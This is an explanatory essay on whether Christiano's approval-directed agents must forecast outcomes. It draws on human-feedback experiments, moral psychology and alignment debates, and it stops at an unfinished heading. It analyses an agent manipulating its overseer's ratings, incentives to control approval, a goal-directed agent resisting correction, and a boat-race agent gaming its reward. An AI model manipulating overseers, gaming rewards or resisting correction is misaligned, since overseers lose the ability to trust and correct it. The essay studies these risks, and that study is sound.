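# Does predicting an overseer's approval require modeling the outcomes of actions?

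## What is an approval-directed agent, and why might it have to forecast outcomes?

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of AI system that chooses each action by predicting how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate it. Approval here means the overseer's rating of a single action in a given situation. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the design in a December 2014 essay. The essay is now the page *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI safety.

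An approval-directed agent chooses each action by estimating which one its overseer would approve of most. Christiano proposed it when most AI safety researchers assumed that advanced systems would pursue goals and were studying how to make those goals agreeable to people. He expected such an agent to do most of the useful work of a goal-pursuing system and to be easier to define and less sensitive to mistakes.

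The standing objection is that the machine would end up choosing by outcomes anyway. People rate actions largely by the outcomes they expect, so a machine that predicts those ratings well has to forecast outcomes too. If it then chooses the action with the highest predicted rating, it is hard to see how it differs from an agent with a goal.

### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano explains the proposal with two characters, a human overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

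The ratings are hypothetical, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, which is much of the scheme's appeal. One Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. When a decision has to be made in a second, Arthur can predict what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought. Hugh can also (hypothetically) judge very small steps, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final moves. The imagined Hugh can have powerful computers, assistants or the benefit of hindsight. Christiano wanted to scale up overseer and agent together, so that Arthur might advise Hugh on his ratings or oversee a more capable successor. The word "overseer" therefore covers a person with AI help as well as a person alone.

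The essay sketches several ways to build this. In the easiest, Arthur contains a question-answering system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. For each action, the program queries this system for the number from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It then takes the action with the highest expected answer. In a harder case, nobody can put the question to Arthur in words, so Arthur has to learn what approval is from examples. Hugh occasionally enters a rating for some action at some time, possibly an action Arthur never took, and Arthur updates a statistical model of the ratings. Both designs depend on an approval predictor, which estimates what rating an action would get.

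This design limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Christiano put the quality of its decisions at the lower of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. In chess, Arthur would choose moves that Hugh would think are good, even when an ideal player would see better ones. If Hugh could not see why a sacrifice wins, even with the hours and assistants he is imagined to have, Arthur would not play it.

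### The two choice rules

The natural contrast is with an outcome-directed agent, also called a consequentialist agent, which takes the action whose consequences, by its own forecast, score highest. Write *s* for the situation, *a* for an action and *o* for an outcome. The approval-directed agent's rule is:

choose the *a* with the largest Â(*s*, *a*), where Â(*s*, *a*) = E[the rating Hugh would give *a* in *s*]

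E stands for the expected value, the average over everything the agent thinks possible. The outcome-directed agent's rule is:

choose the *a* with the largest Σ P(*o* | *s*, *a*) · U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

Here P(*o* | *s*, *a*) is the agent's own probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and U(*o*) is the score the agent gives that outcome.

Both rules maximize a quantity, but the quantities differ. The outcome-directed rule explicitly includes the agent's own forecast and scoring of outcomes. The approval-directed rule doesn't mention outcomes, so they can matter only because Hugh cares about them. The dispute is about what the agent must contain to compute Â correctly.

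### Reward, action values and myopic training

Much of the later argument borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving scores. A reward is the number the agent receives at a given step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, states the agent's aim as choosing a policy, a rule for picking actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The action-value function, written Q, is the expected total of present and discounted future reward from taking an action and then acting well:

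Q(*s*, *a*) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the reward for the action itself and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that come after it.

A kitchen robot must decide one evening whether to soak dried beans. Soaking them is a nuisance, with a reward of −1 tonight, but allows a good dinner tomorrow, worth 10. Leaving them in the packet has a reward of 0 tonight and leads to toast tomorrow, worth 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, soaking has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and leaving them has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the robot towards soaking the beans, because the value of tonight's action includes tomorrow's discounted reward.

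Myopic training removes that link by reinforcing each action only according to its immediate score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes this as equivalent to setting γ to 0. A robot trained this way on tonight's reward alone leaves the beans in the packet, because doing so earns 0 rather than −1.

But an immediate score can also account for an action's later effects. Suppose the cook who owns the robot immediately adds a number for how much each action helps tomorrow, 9 for soaking and 2 for leaving the packet shut. Soaking now gets −1 + 9 = 8 and leaving gets 0 + 2 = 2, so the robot learns to soak, although it never receives any reward from tomorrow. The only foresight deliberately supplied to it is in the cook's number. Farquhar and colleagues use this method. Their agent maximizes the sum of an instantaneous reward and an approval term, which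 they define as the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects.

The cook's rating is foresight approval if she gives it before the action's results are known, and hindsight approval if she waits until she has eaten the dinner. Farquhar and colleagues rule out hindsight approval by requiring that approval not depend on observing what the agent's action led to. Christiano's essay allows it, listing hindsight among the resources that the hypothetical Hugh might draw on.

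Several exchanges on the subject have confused myopic training with approval direction. Myopic training describes how a system was trained, while approval direction, as Christiano defined it, describes how the system decides. Myopic training may be a way to get an approval-directed system, but it doesn't guarantee one. Farquhar and colleagues themselves point out that myopically trained agents can learn policies that work over long stretches of time, much as language models trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) produce coherent paragraphs.

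### The objection in five steps

With the cook and the robot in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. Overseers approve actions for their expected consequences. The cook gives soaking a high number because of tomorrow's dinner. A bowl of wet beans has nothing else to recommend it.
2. An accurate predictor must track whatever the ratings depend on. If the cook would rate soaking low on an evening when everyone is about to leave for a week, a predictor that takes no account of tomorrow will get that evening wrong.
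3. So an accurate predictor of approval must forecast consequences. To estimate the number that soaking would get, the robot has to work out what soaking leads to.
4. Taking the top-scored action under such a forecast is selecting by consequences. The robot goes through its options, traces each one to a dinner, and takes the option with the best dinner at the end of it.
5. So the approval-directed agent is an outcome-directed agent after all.

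If step (1) holds in its purest form, Hugh's rating of an action is the expected score of its outcomes as he sees them, Σ Pᴴ(*o* | *s*, *a*) · Uᴴ(*o*), where Pᴴ stands for Hugh's probabilities and Uᴴ for his scores. Substituting this sum for the rating in the approval-directed rule gives that rule the same form as the outcome-directed rule, except for the superscript H. The outcome-directed agent uses its own forecast, while the approval-directed agent uses its estimate of Hugh's.

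### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The five steps carry two conclusions that are easy to run together.

The weak conclusion is that the agent contains forecasts of consequences, meaning that it represents what would follow from its actions. Steps (1) to (3) are enough to establish this. The strong conclusion is that the agent pursues outcomes. Its forecasts would then determine what it does, not just inform its estimate of the overseer's opinion. If it found a better route to the outcome it favoured, it would take that route whether or not the overseer would have liked it. The strong conclusion also requires steps (4) and (5).

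The kitchen robot could forecast outcomes without choosing its actions by them. Suppose it predicts that cooking unsoaked beans in a pressure cooker would make a better dinner than soaking them, but also that the cook distrusts pressure cookers and would still give the idea a low rating after thinking it over. The robot then contains a good forecast of consequences, so the weak conclusion is true of it. If it soaks the beans anyway, it is choosing by the cook's rating. An outcome-directed robot with the same knowledge and the goal of making good dinners would use the pressure cooker.

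Christiano never needed to deny the weak conclusion. He wrote in the 2014 essay that in many cases, "perhaps a majority", the rules of thumb for approval-directed and goal-directed behaviour will coincide. When he decides what he wants a piece of software to do next, he very often starts by asking what end result he wants. In such cases, he thought, the approaches differ in how people think about the whole system's behaviour and which properties they try to preserve as they design it. Someone who accepts the strong conclusion will say that even this modest claim concedes too much.

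### What is at stake in the strong conclusion

Christiano hoped for two things from approval direction that would be in doubt if the strong conclusion were true. One is graceful failure. He argued that a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would actively oppose its users and have a motive to conceal the problem from them, while an error in setting up approval direction should do less harm. In his example, Hugh has become apathetic and rates proposals only superficially. Arthur then behaves lackadaisically rather than pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values with full force, and people notice quickly unless Hugh approved of actions that hid the mistake. Likewise, if Arthur turns out to be much cleverer than Hugh expected, the only problem is that Arthur cannot use all of its intelligence.

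In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano extended the argument to act-based agents, which include approval-directed agents and systems that imitate their users. An agent needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans", he wrote, to guess that the user would not approve of being killed. He argued that a wide range of interpretations close to a person's true preferences are good enough. An agent that starts with any of them will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which over time will lead it to the right interpretation. He made a related point about deference in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, where he considered an agent deciding whether to take apart its user's brain to learn everything in it. Designers would like the agent to recognize its own limitations and hold back. Christiano thought an approval-directed framework produces this behaviour almost immediately,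 since predicting the user's opinion of the plan doesn't take much intelligence.

The other hope is that an approval-directed agent won't manipulate its overseer. An agent that maximizes the ratings it receives has an obvious reason to manipulate the person who gives them. Christiano compared Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its total future reward, and wrote that Arthur, unlike AIXI, "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". He explained why with a numerical example. Action X would cause Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2. Action Y has no such effect, but Hugh rates Y 0.1 higher than X whether or not he has been influenced. Suppose his uninfluenced ratings are 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y. An agent that maximizes the rating it receives would do X, because X would influence Hugh and get 0.7, while Y would get only 0.6. Arthur instead compares the ratings Hugh would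 give both actions in the same state. Y is rated higher either way, at 0.6 against 0.5 if Hugh is uninfluenced and 0.8 against 0.7 if he is influenced. The argument depends on Hugh being able to rate actions that Arthur does not take.

It has a gap, which Christiano acknowledged. If the influenced Hugh ranks the manipulation first and the uninfluenced Hugh ranks it last, Arthur's choice depends on how likely it already thinks the manipulation is, and a high enough estimate can be self-fulfilling. The trained version of the idea also leaves room for manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that their agent has no incentive at any step to control later situations or later rewards, whereas an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them. But their agent still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to get,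 for instance by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well.

So Christiano only ever had partial protection in mind, and the strong conclusion puts even that in doubt. An agent that uses its own forecasts to pursue outcomes has a reason to keep a mistaken goal from being corrected, and it would treat Hugh's opinions as one more thing in the world to influence.

### Who has pressed or conceded which step

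Christiano advises Hugh to rate actions by their expected consequences, which comes close to granting step (1), that overseers approve actions for those consequences. Early critics of the essay went further and said that people cannot rate actions any other way. In their view, nobody approves of moving a foot six inches to the left for its own sake, only as part of walking somewhere for some purpose. Experiments can provide evidence on whether real overseers rate mainly by expected consequences or often by habit and rule.

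Step (2) depends almost entirely on how accurate the predictor must be. A predictor that must be right in every case has to track everything the ratings depend on, but one that must be right only in the usual cases may be able to rely on regularities. Christiano suggested that even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. A predictor could apply that rule without predicting the consequences of any particular loss of control.

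He conceded more on step (3), that the predictor must forecast consequences. In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* he asked readers to imagine having to earn the approval of an alien overseer. A sensible strategy is to watch the aliens, infer what they value, and take actions that help them get it. A good predictor of approval could do the same, he wrote, and could use ordinary observations of cause and effect to make up for scarce approval data. It would need just enough ratings to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes. This suggests that a capable predictor would probably use a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to work out what an action would lead to. It does not settle whether the predictor needs one, or whether it must forecast the actual outcome or only the outcome Hugh has in mind, which are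 different in the pressure cooker example.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a different argument about step (3). *Possibility of act-based agents*, on a machine-learning wiki by IssaRice, includes her note in a collection of doubts. Taylor argued that any predictor of a system containing consequentialists, such as a human in a room, must be using "some kind of consequentialist machinery internally". Her concern is that if a predictor has to decide which calculations are worth doing to foresee Hugh's answer, it may already be choosing means to an end before Arthur acts.

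Step (4), that taking the top-scored action is selecting by consequences, has drawn the most direct attacks. One of the doubts that IssaRice collected is that maximizing approval still means taking the action with the highest score, so the familiar problems of maximizers may return. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, put the worry mathematically, arguing that any approval function is also the action-value function of some reward. Christiano himself admitted, in the essay on act-based agents at Arbital, that it is "not entirely clear what the key difference is" between such agents and traditional rational ones. He pointed out that a chess player can like castling as a move, want to keep the bishop, want to win the game, want the research team's respect, and want a fulfilling life, and that it isn't clear where in this series preferences about actions become preferences about outcomes.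 Two separate questions arise here. The first is whether the most approved action is also the one with the best outcome. The second is whether an agent that forecasts consequences to predict a rating differs in kind from one that forecasts them to choose among them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for the final step by supposing that the predictor learns a slightly wrong theory of the overseer's goals and acts on it. Christiano objected that such a predictor would be making a comically bad prediction of the human. He was less sure whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour internally, which was one of his three main concerns in 2014. He called this probably the most important question to follow up, and guessed that the answer would depend "on how AI plays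 out".

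## Do overseers approve actions because of the consequences they expect?

On Arbital, Christiano advises that Hugh should rate actions by their expected consequences. This partly settles the question, because step (1) of the objection is true of any overseer who follows that advice. Experiments are needed to find out how people judge actions without it.

### The bridge that may collapse

Christiano thought that in simple environments Hugh could rate the best action 1 and everything else 0. That works if Arthur knows exactly what Hugh will say, but it can go badly wrong if Arthur is unsure. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It also thinks that Hugh knows for sure whether the bridge will hold. Arthur drives, because driving has a 99% chance of being the best action and so has an expected rating of 0.99,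 compared with 0.01 for staying put.

With all-or-nothing ratings, Arthur would drive whether a collapse meant wet feet or several deaths, because a slight mistake and a fatal one both get a 0. Suppose the chance of a collapse is 1%, and that to Hugh a safe crossing is worth 1, staying put is worth 0 and a collapse is worth −1,000. The expected value of driving is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so Arthur should stay. Hugh can get this result on a scale from 0 to 1 by rating a safe crossing 1, a crossing that ends in the river 0, and staying put about 0.999. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but that is now lower than the rating for staying.

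Christiano proposed two remedies. One is for Hugh's ratings to reflect the utilities of the possible outcomes as far as he knows them, with a very bad rating for wrongly driving and a small penalty for too much caution. The other is to rate the decision by what Arthur knew at the time. Hugh would then give a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, and would mark Arthur down for crossing in ignorance even if the bridge was sound. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both. Either way, Hugh has to consider what might follow from each action and how much it would matter, rather than only ranking the actions.

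One piece of the advice fits step (1) less neatly. In high-stakes settings, Christiano wrote, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. The consultation then only causes a delay. Hugh approves of it because an agent with this habit will also ask when it is wrong about what he wants. The consequences of the general policy justify his rating, rather than those of the single act.

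### Trainers who rate each action

Researchers had built agents much like Arthur before Christiano wrote. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, an agent that learns from a person who watches it and presses one key for good and another for bad. TAMER fits a function Ĥ(*s*, *a*) to the trainer's signals and takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It doesn't add up the signals it might get later. Knox and Stone thought it didn't need to, because an attentive trainer can consider the long-term effects of an action before pressing a key.

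Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained them on Mountain Car, a standard test problem. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of about 66 lines a game, while the four other methods in the comparison cleared five or fewer at that stage. Three of those methods eventually did far better, but only after at least 1,500 games. The Mountain Car result is stronger evidence for step (1). The car sits between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top, so a trainer who praised only movement towards the goal would leave a TAMER agent stuck on the slope. The agents collected more total reward over a run, on average, than two versions of a standard learning algorithm.

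So the trainers' signals must have tracked where each push was leading, though the trainers need not have forecast it. A Mountain Car trainer can get good results by praising any push in the direction the car is already rolling, and a Tetris trainer by praising whatever keeps the stack tidy. These rules work because of the consequences, but a trainer can follow them without thinking about the consequences each time.

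Short-sighted learners also do well with human trainers for a reason that doesn't depend on the trainers' foresight. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports six experiments on how heavily agents should discount future signals from people. The experiments showed that people tend to give more praise than blame. If reaching the goal ends the session, an agent that values future praise may do better by going in circles to collect it. An agent that attends only to the immediate signal avoids this problem, whether or not its trainer looked ahead. When the task continued after the agent reached the goal, the problem shrank, and agents that valued future signals could also learn the task. TAMER's success is therefore weaker evidence that its trainers looked ahead than it first appears.

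For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Each participant first learned that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In two practice walks, a bad dog went straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a safe detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider coded from −50 to 50, with scolding and a mild electric shock marked on one side and treats and praise on the other.

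The first step of the third walk was the same for everyone, on the same route to the same square. People who had watched a bad dog praised the step, giving it an average of 9.8. Those who had watched an alright dog or a good dog punished it, with averages of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people rate an action by comparing it with what they have come to expect. Their mathematical model for this is the advantage function:

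A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Q here is the expected total reward if the learner takes action *a* and then carries on as it usually does, and V is the expected total if it does what it usually does from the start. Their learning algorithm, COACH, treats the trainer's feedback as an estimate of this difference. In the kitchen robot example, the cook's feedback on an action therefore depends on what the robot usually does. Soaking the beans has a Q-value of 8, and leaving them in the packet has a Q-value of 1.8. If the robot always leaves them, V is 1.8, and the feedback for soaking is 8 − 1.8 = 6.2. Once it always soaks them, V is 8, so the feedback is 0 for soaking and −6.2 for leaving them.

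On this model, step (1) still holds, with a small correction. V is the same for every action available to the learner, so subtracting it shifts all the ratings equally, and expected consequences still determine which action is rated highest. But an approval predictor that pooled ratings from different months without accounting for the change in baseline would make mistakes.

The dog experiment can also be read another way, though. The participants knew they were training something, and praising a bad dog for a mediocre route is a sensible way to improve it. MacGlashan and colleagues describe it as a useful strategy to reward an inferior action while it is an improvement, then punish it once the learner can do better. Someone who does this chooses the rating partly for its effect, not just to report how good the action was.

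### Regret and the reward so far

The largest body of evidence comes from people's comparisons of short segments of behaviour. Most systems that learn from such comparisons assume that people prefer the segment with the larger partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. If that were right, raters would be ignoring everything that happens after the segment ends, which would count against step (1).

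Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people's preferences depend on regret instead. They compare two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second clip's return and the crash in the first hasn't happened yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

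Regret measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible play. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

V\*(start) − [rewards in the segment + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the total reward that an ideal player could still collect from a given position. An ideal segment has a regret of 0 and any other has a positive regret. For a single action, regret is simply V\*(*s*) − Q\*(*s*, *a*), where Q\* assumes ideal play afterwards. On the evening of the beans, partial return favours leaving them in the packet, while regret favours soaking, by 0 to 6.2.

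To find out which measure fits people better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 from the van's score, depending on the road surface. A coin adds 1, a roadblock subtracts 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. The researchers recruited people online, translated the rewards into dollars, let participants practise driving the van and then showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After discarding the answers of people who did poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

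When the difference in partial return between the two segments in a pair was held fixed, people still tended to choose the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it started, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. Regret also predicted the choices better than partial return did. Its prediction error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing.

The regret model predicted people's answers better than the partial return model, but neither predicted them well. Their errors mean that the partial return model gave a typical probability of about 54% to the answer a person chose, and the regret model about 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some pairs were nearly equal, which limits how well any model could predict the answers, but much of what people did in this simple game was unrelated to either formula.

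Two features of the design also limit its support for step (1). First, the instructions told participants that the aim was to maximize the van's financial outcome, so the experiment shows how people judge once they know that only outcomes count. Second, the researchers, not the participants, calculated V\*, and they designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to work out. A participant who disliked seeing the van double back would often agree with the regret model without forecasting anything.

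Knox and colleagues also prove a result that explains the trouble at the bridge. If a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10, the gamble is the better choice when the prize is 11 (worth 0.5 on average) and the worse choice when it is 9 (worth −0.5). But a person who always prefers the better result will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so a learner can't tell from any number of these rankings whether the prize is 11 or 9. A person who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and safety when it is 9, however the gamble turned out, so a learner can tell from their preferences which choice is right. Christiano's all-or-nothing Hugh likewise tells Arthur which result is best but not how much is at stake.

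A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines systems whose designers assume that people go by partial return when they really go by regret. Such a system learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, Q\* − V\*, which is regret with the sign reversed. Its value is 0 for the best action in every situation and negative for the rest. A system that has learned it correctly can take the highest-scoring action each time without planning. Designers who mistake the scores for rewards and have the system maximize their sum get the same behaviour with more computation, since no sequence of actions can total more than zero. Errors in the learned scores can change that behaviour, because the system gains by repeating any loop of actions with a positive total.

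The follow-up adds no evidence about people, because a computer applying the regret model generated all the preferences in its experiments. It does clarify that, if the 2022 result holds, a rating would be a single number for an action that already takes the future into account. Knox and colleagues argue that the scores used to fine-tune chatbots on human preferences may be such numbers. Developers usually treat a reply's score as a reward and ignore all later rewards. In a conversation with several turns, this makes little sense unless the score already includes those later rewards.

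### How easily people change their way of judging

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the most informative recent test of whether researchers can steer people from one way of judging to another. The researchers tried three methods in similar driving games. They showed one group of participants each segment's regret or partial return, trained a second group to judge by one of these measures, and changed only the wording of the question for a third.

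The display and the training both brought people's choices close to whichever measure the researchers were targeting. But when people had to apply their training to a new game, they stopped conforming to one of the measures, possibly from fatigue, and rewording the question had significant effects only for some measures in some settings. Still, people who can switch between counting the reward so far and judging the whole course of play don't have one fixed way of approving. Step (1) therefore depends partly on how someone asks for the rating. This supports Christiano, whose Hugh gets instructions, but it also supports the critics, because an overseer who follows those instructions judges by consequences.

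Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw a further distinction that the 2022 experiment could not test, because nothing in the delivery game depended on chance. In one of their examples a vehicle can enter a tunnel and come out at a random exit, one of which has a sheep on it. If a reckless driver gets lucky, a person who judges the outcome will approve and a person who judges the decision will not. Both care about consequences, but only the judge of outcomes cares about the ones that actually happened. (Feedback that waits for results raises separate problems.)

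Researchers also disagree about how much raters can foresee, though the three papers here all reject the idea that raters count only the rewards so far. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model by Marklund and Van Roy in which people add the rewards they have seen to those they anticipate from the final position. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining its likely ending. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires evaluators to know or estimate the advantage of each action, and proposes a compromise between regret and partial return that requires less knowledge.

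### Disliking an act and disliking its result

These experiments used games with a score, where people don't care about an action like turning a van left for its own sake. But people object to lying, stealing and hitting, and may do so for reasons other than the consequences they expect.

In *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed an explanation based on the same reinforcement learning theory that the engineers use. He argued that people value actions in two ways. They can use a mental model of cause and effect to predict an action's outcome, and value the action by that outcome. They can also attach a value to the action itself, learned from how similar actions turned out in the past. A child who has often seen hitting end in tears and punishment comes to feel that hitting is bad without having to picture the tears.

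This makes the word "because" in step (1) ambiguous. On Cushman's account, the child learned to disapprove of hitting because of its past consequences, but isn't forecasting any consequences when the feeling arises. The rest of the objection depends only on whether the overseer forecasts consequences. If Hugh's rating depends on the kind of action he is looking at, an approval predictor can predict the rating by recognizing the kind, even when the usual consequences would not follow.

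To test whether people object to an action itself or to the harm they expect from it, researchers can keep the action and remove the harm. Cushman, Gray, Gaffey and Mendes did this in *Simulating Murder* (2012). Participants performed acts such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face, knowing they would cause no harm. Performing these acts constricted blood vessels, a sign of stress, more than watching someone else perform them or making harmless movements that took the same effort. Expected harm can't explain this, since the participants expected none. The study measured a bodily reaction rather than asking for a rating, but it also found that people with stronger reactions of this kind were less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma.

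Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman connected the aversion to moral judgment more directly in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (2014). They asked people how upset they would be to see someone suffer, for instance by falling down stairs, and to do something unpleasant but harmless, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. In four experiments, dislike of harmless acts predicted condemnation of harmful behaviour in moral dilemmas better than dislike of seeing suffering did. A fifth experiment varied both how unpleasant the act was to perform and how much suffering it would cause, and each had a large separate effect on people's judgments.

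The fifth experiment suggests a more realistic formula for Hugh's rating than the pure version of step (1):

rating of *a* in *s* = Σ Pᴴ(*o* | *s*, *a*) · Uᴴ(*o*) + *h*(*s*, *a*)

The sum is still the expected score of the outcomes as Hugh sees them. The extra term *h* stands for how he feels about that kind of action in that kind of situation. If all the available actions have the same *h*, as left and right turns do in the delivery game, the consequences alone determine how the actions rank. If one of the actions is a lie, the ranking may also depend on *h*.

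### The dispute between Ngo and Shah

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed about this in a 2020 exchange on myopic training. Ngo held that people think in terms of outcomes by default. He was considering very capable agents that come up with new strategies. An overseer has no existing opinion of an action nobody has tried before, so Ngo expected the overseer to predict its outcome and approve or disapprove on that basis.

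Shah answered that this didn't match his experience at all. He thought people mostly follow habits and heuristics they have picked up over the years, and try to predict consequences only when they meet something novel. His example was the well-known ethics case in which a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others. Most people reject this at once, and Shah doubted that they do so by predicting the outcomes and adding them up.

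The transplant case can't decide the matter alone. Someone who rejects the killing might be thinking of what would happen to hospitals if patients had to fear their surgeons, and that is a forecast, even if the person makes it in a second. The fake gun is better evidence for Shah because there is no such consequence to forecast. His boat race example is open to both readings. An agent that was supposed to win the race learned to drive in circles and collect points, and Shah argued that a person watching would have disapproved of the circling. The person surely would have, but may have done so because they expected that a boat going in circles would not win.

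Shah and Ngo disagree less than it seems, because Shah's exception for novel situations is the case Ngo cared about most. Shah also granted that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on how good the consequences are. He hoped to avoid this by giving the overseer enough AI help to stay more intelligent than the agent, and thought such an overseer could also judge actions in other ways. Ngo replied that he too had been assuming a more intelligent overseer, and that the answer would depend on how the AI help worked. Neither had an experiment on such overseers, and the studies of games and moral dilemmas didn't test them either.

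### Where step (1) holds

Step (1) is strongest for tasks that consist of many small actions towards an agreed result, where no action matters for its own sake. Examples include driving the delivery van, playing chess, writing most software and soaking beans. People's ratings in such tasks follow long-run value at least roughly, and training can make them follow it more closely. In familiar tasks, an overseer may rate actions by rule of thumb. When the task is new and the results are distant, the overseer has no rule of thumb, and it is hard to see what they could use except a forecast.

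Hugh's imagined hours of reflection should also make his approval depend more on the consequences he expects. The dog trainers and the van's judges responded to what they had just seen, while Hugh has time to work out what an action would lead to. More thought should also reduce the influence of habit on his ratings. He may still object to certain kinds of act, since many moral philosophers who have thought about the transplant case for years still reject the killing.

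Step (1) is weakest for acts that people condemn as a category, such as killing, deceiving someone or breaking a promise. An overseer may rate these acts low even if they agree that the results would be good. Such acts are a small share of what an agent does, but they include much of what the designers of a powerful agent would most want it to refuse.

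## Must the agent forecast the outcome, or only the overseer's opinion of it?

A robot that predicts the cook's rating for soaking beans could forecast what soaking will lead to or what the cook thinks it will lead to. If she rates before dinner, her rating depends directly only on what she thinks. Step (3) of the objection, that an accurate predictor of approval must forecast consequences, doesn't specify which of these the predictor must forecast.

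If the overseer rates actions purely by their expected consequences, the approval predictor has to estimate the overseer's probabilities, Pᴴ, instead of using its own, P, as an outcome-directed agent would. Whether this matters in practice depends on whether the agent or the overseer has more information.

### The diamond in one of two boxes

On Arbital, Christiano described an AI that has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People could find out which if they reflected for long enough, but to guide the AI well, an overseer only has to judge which box is the better bet given the AI's evidence and time. Christiano argued that if the overseer thinks for at least as long as the AI and uses at least as much evidence, predicting the overseer's conclusion is just as good as predicting where the diamond is.

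He used the example to argue that rating actions is a much smaller job than rating outcomes. People might have to learn more than humanity yet knows and settle every open question about their values before they could judge a whole future properly. But they need to know only what the AI knows, "and nothing more", to judge its action well enough to guide the AI.

Some numbers show why this works. Suppose Arthur has weighed the boxes and thinks there is a 60% chance that the diamond is in A, and that Hugh rates the choice of a box by how likely he thinks it is to contain the diamond. If Hugh has the same evidence as Arthur, he rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. If Hugh has looked inside, he rates the right box 1 and the wrong one 0. Arthur doesn't know which is which, so he expects A to get 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. He picks A in both cases. The general rule is the law of total expectation:

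E[ E[V | Hugh's evidence] | Arthur's evidence ] = E[V | Arthur's evidence]

V is the value of the outcome. The rule applies if Hugh has all of Arthur's evidence and Arthur expects Hugh to reason from his evidence the way Arthur would. Arthur can't expect Hugh's extra evidence to push the estimate in any particular direction, so Arthur's own estimate is also his best prediction of Hugh's.

Now suppose Hugh knows less than Arthur. He hasn't seen the weights, has heard a rumour that favours B, and rates B at 0.7 and A at 0.3. Arthur knows all this and picks B, although he thinks B has only a 40% chance of being right.

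This also explains Christiano's claim that whichever of the agent and the overseer is less able limits the quality of a decision. By Arthur's estimate, he finds the diamond 60% of the time when Hugh has looked inside the boxes, which is as well as Arthur could do alone. When Hugh relies on rumour, Arthur finds it 40% of the time, which is as well as Hugh could do alone. On Arbital, Christiano describes the extreme case, in which an Arthur clever enough to predict Hugh's every answer would simply do what Hugh instructs.

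So step (3) is true in two senses. Arthur can best predict the rating by forecasting the outcome himself when Hugh is better informed than he is. If Hugh is less informed, Arthur needs to know what Hugh has heard, and knowing the weights of the boxes doesn't help him.

### Repair, replace or wait

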